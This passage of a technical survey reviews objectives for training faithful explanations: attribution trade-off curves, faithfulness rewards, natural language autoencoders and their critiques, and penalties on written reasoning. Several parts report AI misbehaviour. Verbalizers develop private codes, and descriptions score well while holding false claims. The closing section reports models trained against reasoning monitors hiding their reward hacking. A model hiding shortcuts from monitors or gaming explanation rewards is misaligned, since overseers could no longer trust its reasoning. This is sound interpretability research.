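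### Reporting a curve

Results from a single setting don't show how much they depend on the coefficient. A trade-off curve shows this by plotting one measure against another for a range of settings. Yoshikawa and Iwata plot insertion and deletion scores against accuracy for six values of η from 0.5 to 3.0. For each η, they use a weighted sum to select one of the trained predictors. Different values can select the same predictor, so some curves have fewer than six distinct points. A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise, as it did with the third husky map. Plotting every trained predictor would avoid both problems without extra training.

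Zhang and McMillan plot the insertion score against 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of that score that survives without the channels behind the clean prediction. Their figures for EQO with each filter are:

| Filter | Insertion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VM | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| IVM | 0.489 | 0.365 | 0.561 | 0.417 |
| AVM | 0.557 | 0.424 | 0.601 | 0.413 |
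| IBM | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| None | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |

A higher insertion score and a lower ρ are better. On VGG16, VM beats IVM on both measures, and IBM narrowly beats AVM on both. The choice is therefore between VM, which depends more on the clean channels, and IBM, which has the higher insertion score. On ResNet50, AVM beats VM on both measures, so the best compromise differs between the two networks.

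The table has a wide gap on VGG16 between IBM, where ρ is 0.423, and no filter, where it is 0.793. The combined loss behind ClipGrad could fill this gap with a β_int of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, which would weaken the harmful gradients instead of blocking them. The results would show whether a little rerouting raises the insertion score a lot or hardly at all.

A useful curve also needs measures that aren't in the loss, such as ρ, because a sweep that plots only the loss terms mostly confirms that the coefficient changed the terms it weights. It needs repeated runs with different random seeds, because neighbouring settings often differ by less than the variation between runs. It should also hold the size of the explanation fixed or vary it explicitly. Karvonen's short fine-tune did worse than full end-to-end training only at the sparsest of his four settings, so reporting that setting alone would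 have led to the opposite conclusion.

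## Do these objectives make explanations in words faithful?

Someone still has to interpret an attribution map or a list of active features. A language model can instead explain a decision in sentences, and researchers have trained models to write such explanations using objectives based on the model's outputs or its activations.

A text is a series of discrete word choices, so gradients can't flow from a score of the text back to the model that wrote it. One solution is to write example explanations and train on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Another is reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a differentiable score. A common version, GRPO, samples several texts for the same prompt, scores each one, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

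### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use an output-based reward. They add a word or phrase to a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. If it switches from "helpful" to "take credit" when Jordan "secretly" stays late, the added word caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The reward for one explanation is

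r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the answer changed, or if it does neither; otherwise 0

They built their data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that always or never mentions the insertion therefore earns an average reward of 0.5. They evaluate a trained model by the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. For example, if there are 50 insertions of each kind, and the model mentions 40 of those that changed its answer and 10 of those that didn't, the average reward is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.6.

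They trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The insertions were either single neutral words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". With neutral words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With hints, it reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, and the highest score on datasets not used in training was 0.691. If both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.664 means that mention and influence agree in about 83% of cases. The two figures for hints need some caution because the paper gives the same pair for a separate experiment.

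In that experiment, supervised training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at detecting this influence, but still left the influential word out of their explanations.

Training on one kind of insertion transferred poorly to the other. Llama trained on neutral words scored 0.178 on hints, but Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model transferred from hints to neutral words. A model could score well without any access to its own decision process by learning which kinds of insertion usually change answers, and such a rule would probably not transfer.

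The reward depends only on whether the explanation mentions the inserted factor, so an explanation that mentions the inserted word "secretly" and then invents three other reasons earns the full reward. Training also made explanations shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues check for mentions by looking for forms of the inserted word, so they miss paraphrases.

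A version of the objection to ID-ExpO also applies here, because training changes the network that the explanation describes. The same weights produce the answers and the explanations, but the labels for which insertions mattered come from the model before training. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may go out of date and that they did not measure how far the answers drifted. They describe the evaluation as using the trained model's current decisions in one place and the original model's in another, so it is unclear which network the scores apply to.

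### Learning from explanations that other methods produce

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, build example explanations from the model's own behaviour. They hide each word of a text in turn, find the word whose removal lowers the probability of the model's answer most, and turn it into an explanation in one of three styles. For the sentence "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the word is "hate". An explanation passes the test if the model's answer changes when they edit the text accordingly. These are the pass rates for Tulu-2 13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on a sentiment task:

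| Style | Example explanation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | hate | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| Redaction | I ___ waking up early | 0.110 | 0.204 |
| Counterfactual | I love waking up early | 0.303 | 0.595 |

The attribution and redaction scores are low, but the examples that the 13B model learned from also passed only 30.4% of the time in those styles. Removing one word often isn't enough to change an answer, however well the explainer chooses it. Across two model sizes, three tasks and three styles, training improved the pass rate in 15 of 18 cases.

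Training on one style of explanation also helped with the others. On the sentiment task, a model trained only to name the important word became better at redacting it and at writing counterfactuals, even though naming the word supports the prediction and the other two styles undo it. Transfer to new tasks was reliable only for the attribution style. Models trained on sentiment gained 0.072 on judging whether one sentence follows from another and 0.044 on classifying news by topic.

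After attribution training on news topics, accuracy on that task fell from 0.750 to 0.532 for the 7B model and from 0.815 to 0.597 for the 13B model, although Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. A model that has become less sure of its answers may change them more easily when a word is removed, which would raise the pass rate without improving the explanations. On the sentiment task, accuracy rose after attribution training, so the gains in pass rate there are more convincing.

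Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, avoid this problem by freezing the predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, and training a copy of it or a different model as the explainer. The explainer learns to predict the results of three interpretability methods: descriptions of what activates an inner feature, the effect of replacing an activation, and the effect of removing part of the input. For the first task, another language model scores from 0 to 100 how closely each description matches the reference.

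A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 as the explainer, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 58.5 for a method that looks up the most similar feature in the training data. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to align its activations with the smaller model's. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. However, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, so similar activations seem to be what matters, and the explainer doesn't need to be the same model. Like DeepFaith, which imitates existing attribution maps, the explainer also learns any errors in the methods it imitates.

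### Putting an activation into words and back

An activation-matching objective needs no example explanations or edited prompts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, at the AI company Anthropic, train two copies of a frozen language model. The verbalizer receives one activation vector h in place of a word and writes a short description of it, z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Both train to reduce

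L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. This is the reconstruction error that sparse autoencoders use, with English text in place of the list of active features. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with minus the error as its reward.

Nothing in this loss requires the description to be readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving, because the two networks only have to understand each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways. They first train both networks on text summaries written by another model, and they then add a KL penalty that keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to those it made after this first stage. (This KL term doesn't compare the predictor's outputs, as the earlier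 KL losses did, so the objective contains no output-based term for the predictor.)

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. On three of Anthropic's Claude models, this fraction rose from 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries to 0.6–0.8 after full training. The descriptions also became more informative about facts the researchers knew were in the text. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the verbalizer was probably not hiding much information in its choice of words.

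Some descriptions led to findings that other methods confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, before the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then stopped using "rabbit", although the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

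The descriptions also contain many false statements. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

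### Does a good reconstruction make the description true?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to recover an activation. In the snow classifier, a reconstructor that had memorized the training photographs could recover the activation from the text "photograph 412", even though that text doesn't mention snow.

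They compare this with a stricter test that intervenes on the model. When a model answers "Austin" to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can replace its inner feature for Texas with one for California and check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". If the explanation were wrong, the answer should not change in this way. The "mouse" experiment also intervenes on the model and shows a causal link. But Šekrst and Geld point out, about a similar experiment, that editing content into an activation may work like adding that content to the prompt. The experiment would then leave open whether the original state was a plan, a belief or something else.

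Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the objection on a published verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B. For each activation, he treated the verbalizer's description as true and compared it with false alternatives. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and he checked which vector was closer to the real activation. When the alternative described a different conversation, the vector from the verbalizer's description was closer in all 320 comparisons.

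The true description won far less often when it was compared with a copy in which another language model had altered one, two or four claims and kept the wording otherwise almost the same. It won only 56% to 64% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With one altered claim, the rate was 60.2%, based on 35 conversations, with a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%.

Making a single claim false hardly worsens the reconstruction. In one description, the false version only changed "trademark" to "copyright". On average, such an edit increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees off, so the effect of one false claim is too small to distinguish from the existing error.

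A weakness in the design could make the result look worse than it is. Denamganaï has to assume that the verbalizer's description is true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many such claims are false. If an edit replaces one false claim with another, the original has no systematic advantage, even with a perfect reconstructor, and the win rate moves towards 50%. On the other hand, the test uses the real activation, which a person reading the description wouldn't have. It also covers only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check against the text, and not claims about the model's plans or intentions, which matter more for oversight.

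Dingeto (2026) reached a similar result by a different approach in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. He replaced specific claims in 1,517 cases with false ones and found that the reconstruction got noticeably worse in only about 2% of cases. This figure is a lower bound, since a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but got much worse when the content words were removed, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the explanation's gist.

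Dingeto also trained small verbalizers on artificial texts whose facts he knew. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly did not rely on this wording. Denamganaï found little sign of such codes in the published model. Its initial training on summaries and the KL penalty may have helped prevent them.

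### Changing the predictor, or checking the claims

Dingeto's remedy is to train the predictor so that its activations are easier to check. His method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to an inner layer while the language model trains. The classifiers have to predict chosen facts, such as whether a particular word occurs in the text. The loss is

L = L_LM + w × L_classifiers

where L_LM is the language model's ordinary cross-entropy and w is a balancing coefficient. Because the classifiers could adapt to the model during training, he evaluates the result with probes, which are new linear classifiers fitted afterwards.

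With 64 chosen words, RECAP raised the cross-entropy of Pythia-160M, a small language model, by 0.010, which is within the noise. A new verbalizer trained on the model's activations then named words that were in the text 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. The probes were more reliable than the verbalizer. Given a true claim and a false one, a probe ranked the true one higher 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it. When Dingeto edited descriptions to contain false words but kept the reconstruction score high, the probe still ranked the true claim higher 95% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it.

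The guarantee covers only the chosen facts. RECAP gave no advantage on words outside the training set, and with 512 chosen words the penalty rose to between 0.14 and 0.20. RECAP also changes the predictor, so it can't explain a model already in use. Replacing the activations at that layer barely changed the model's behaviour, so a fact can be present and checkable without affecting the output.

Dingeto first tried a more direct use of activation matching, training the predictor to move its own activations towards their reconstructions. This removed information that probes could previously read, though the model predicted text as well as before. A reconstruction leaves out whatever the description failed to capture, so a predictor trained to resemble it loses that content too. Activation matching avoids this problem when the clean activations are a fixed target.

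Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, leave the predictor alone and improve the verbalizer. Theirs receives activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B instead of one, plus a learned summary of the activations at earlier positions. In a short final phase of 50 training steps, another language model also scores the accuracy of each description from 1 to 9, and the verbalizer's reward becomes

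reward = −reconstruction error + β × (score − 5)/4

β is set to 0.0213 so that the accuracy term accounts for about half of the variation in the reward. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares each description with others for the same activation, so a term's influence depends on how much it varies, not on its average size. This makes variance a better basis for choosing β than the raw loss values.

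The extra reward substantially raised the share of accurate claims, with no clear loss on most other tests, although the verbalizer became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations. When Bazzani and Mossing applied such supervision throughout training, false claims decreased mostly because the descriptions became vague. One description that had named a Korean language club at a particular university became an "academic event or presentation announcement" involving Korean language or culture. Vague claims are seldom false, so a reward for accuracy needs to be balanced by a reward for detail.

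The accuracy score also doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state, because the scoring model can check descriptions only against the text and some sampled continuations. A description can therefore get a perfect accuracy score and still be wrong about why the model acted as it did.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that a verbalizer can become less useful while its reconstruction improves. Its scores on all their tests rose in the first 100 training steps. After that, it became worse at naming the method behind a maths answer and at conveying when a book was written, even though its reconstruction reward kept rising. They suggest that training gradually replaces such information with details that help more with reconstruction. Stopping when the reconstruction score is highest could therefore produce a less useful verbalizer than stopping earlier.

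### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read that text as an explanation of the answer. Penalising this text can make it less faithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. According to Dingeto's summary, training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning led it to hide its reward hacking rather than become honest, and Baker and colleagues advise against this kind of training.

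A model can lower a penalty on its reasoning equally well by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text. Cheah and colleagues' reward avoids this particular problem because they check whether a factor changed the answer before scoring the explanation, so the model gets no reward for an influential factor it doesn't mention.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, change the gradient but not the reward. They want the information that determines the answer to pass through the written reasoning instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. One version applies a stop-gradient to the connections through which the answer draws directly on the prompt. The model's computation stays the same, as it does with ClipGrad, but training can no longer strengthen that direct route. The method doesn't reward or punish particular words, so it gives the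 model no direct incentive to hide a shortcut.

They tested this method and three related ones on tasks such as arithmetic problems with a hint from "a Stanford professor" that was right 75% of the time. They report that the methods made the models' use of shortcuts more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, made the models less likely to follow wrong hints.

Their main measures compare how strongly the answer's gradient depends on the prompt and on the reasoning. These are close to what the methods change, so whether the reasoning openly mentions the hint is a more independent test. Another measure uses KL divergence to compare the model's answers with and without access to its reasoning. A larger difference should mean that the model relies more on the reasoning, but this measure proved unreliable. It ranked a model that acknowledged the hint's influence in 54.3% of cases above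 one that did so in 89.4%.
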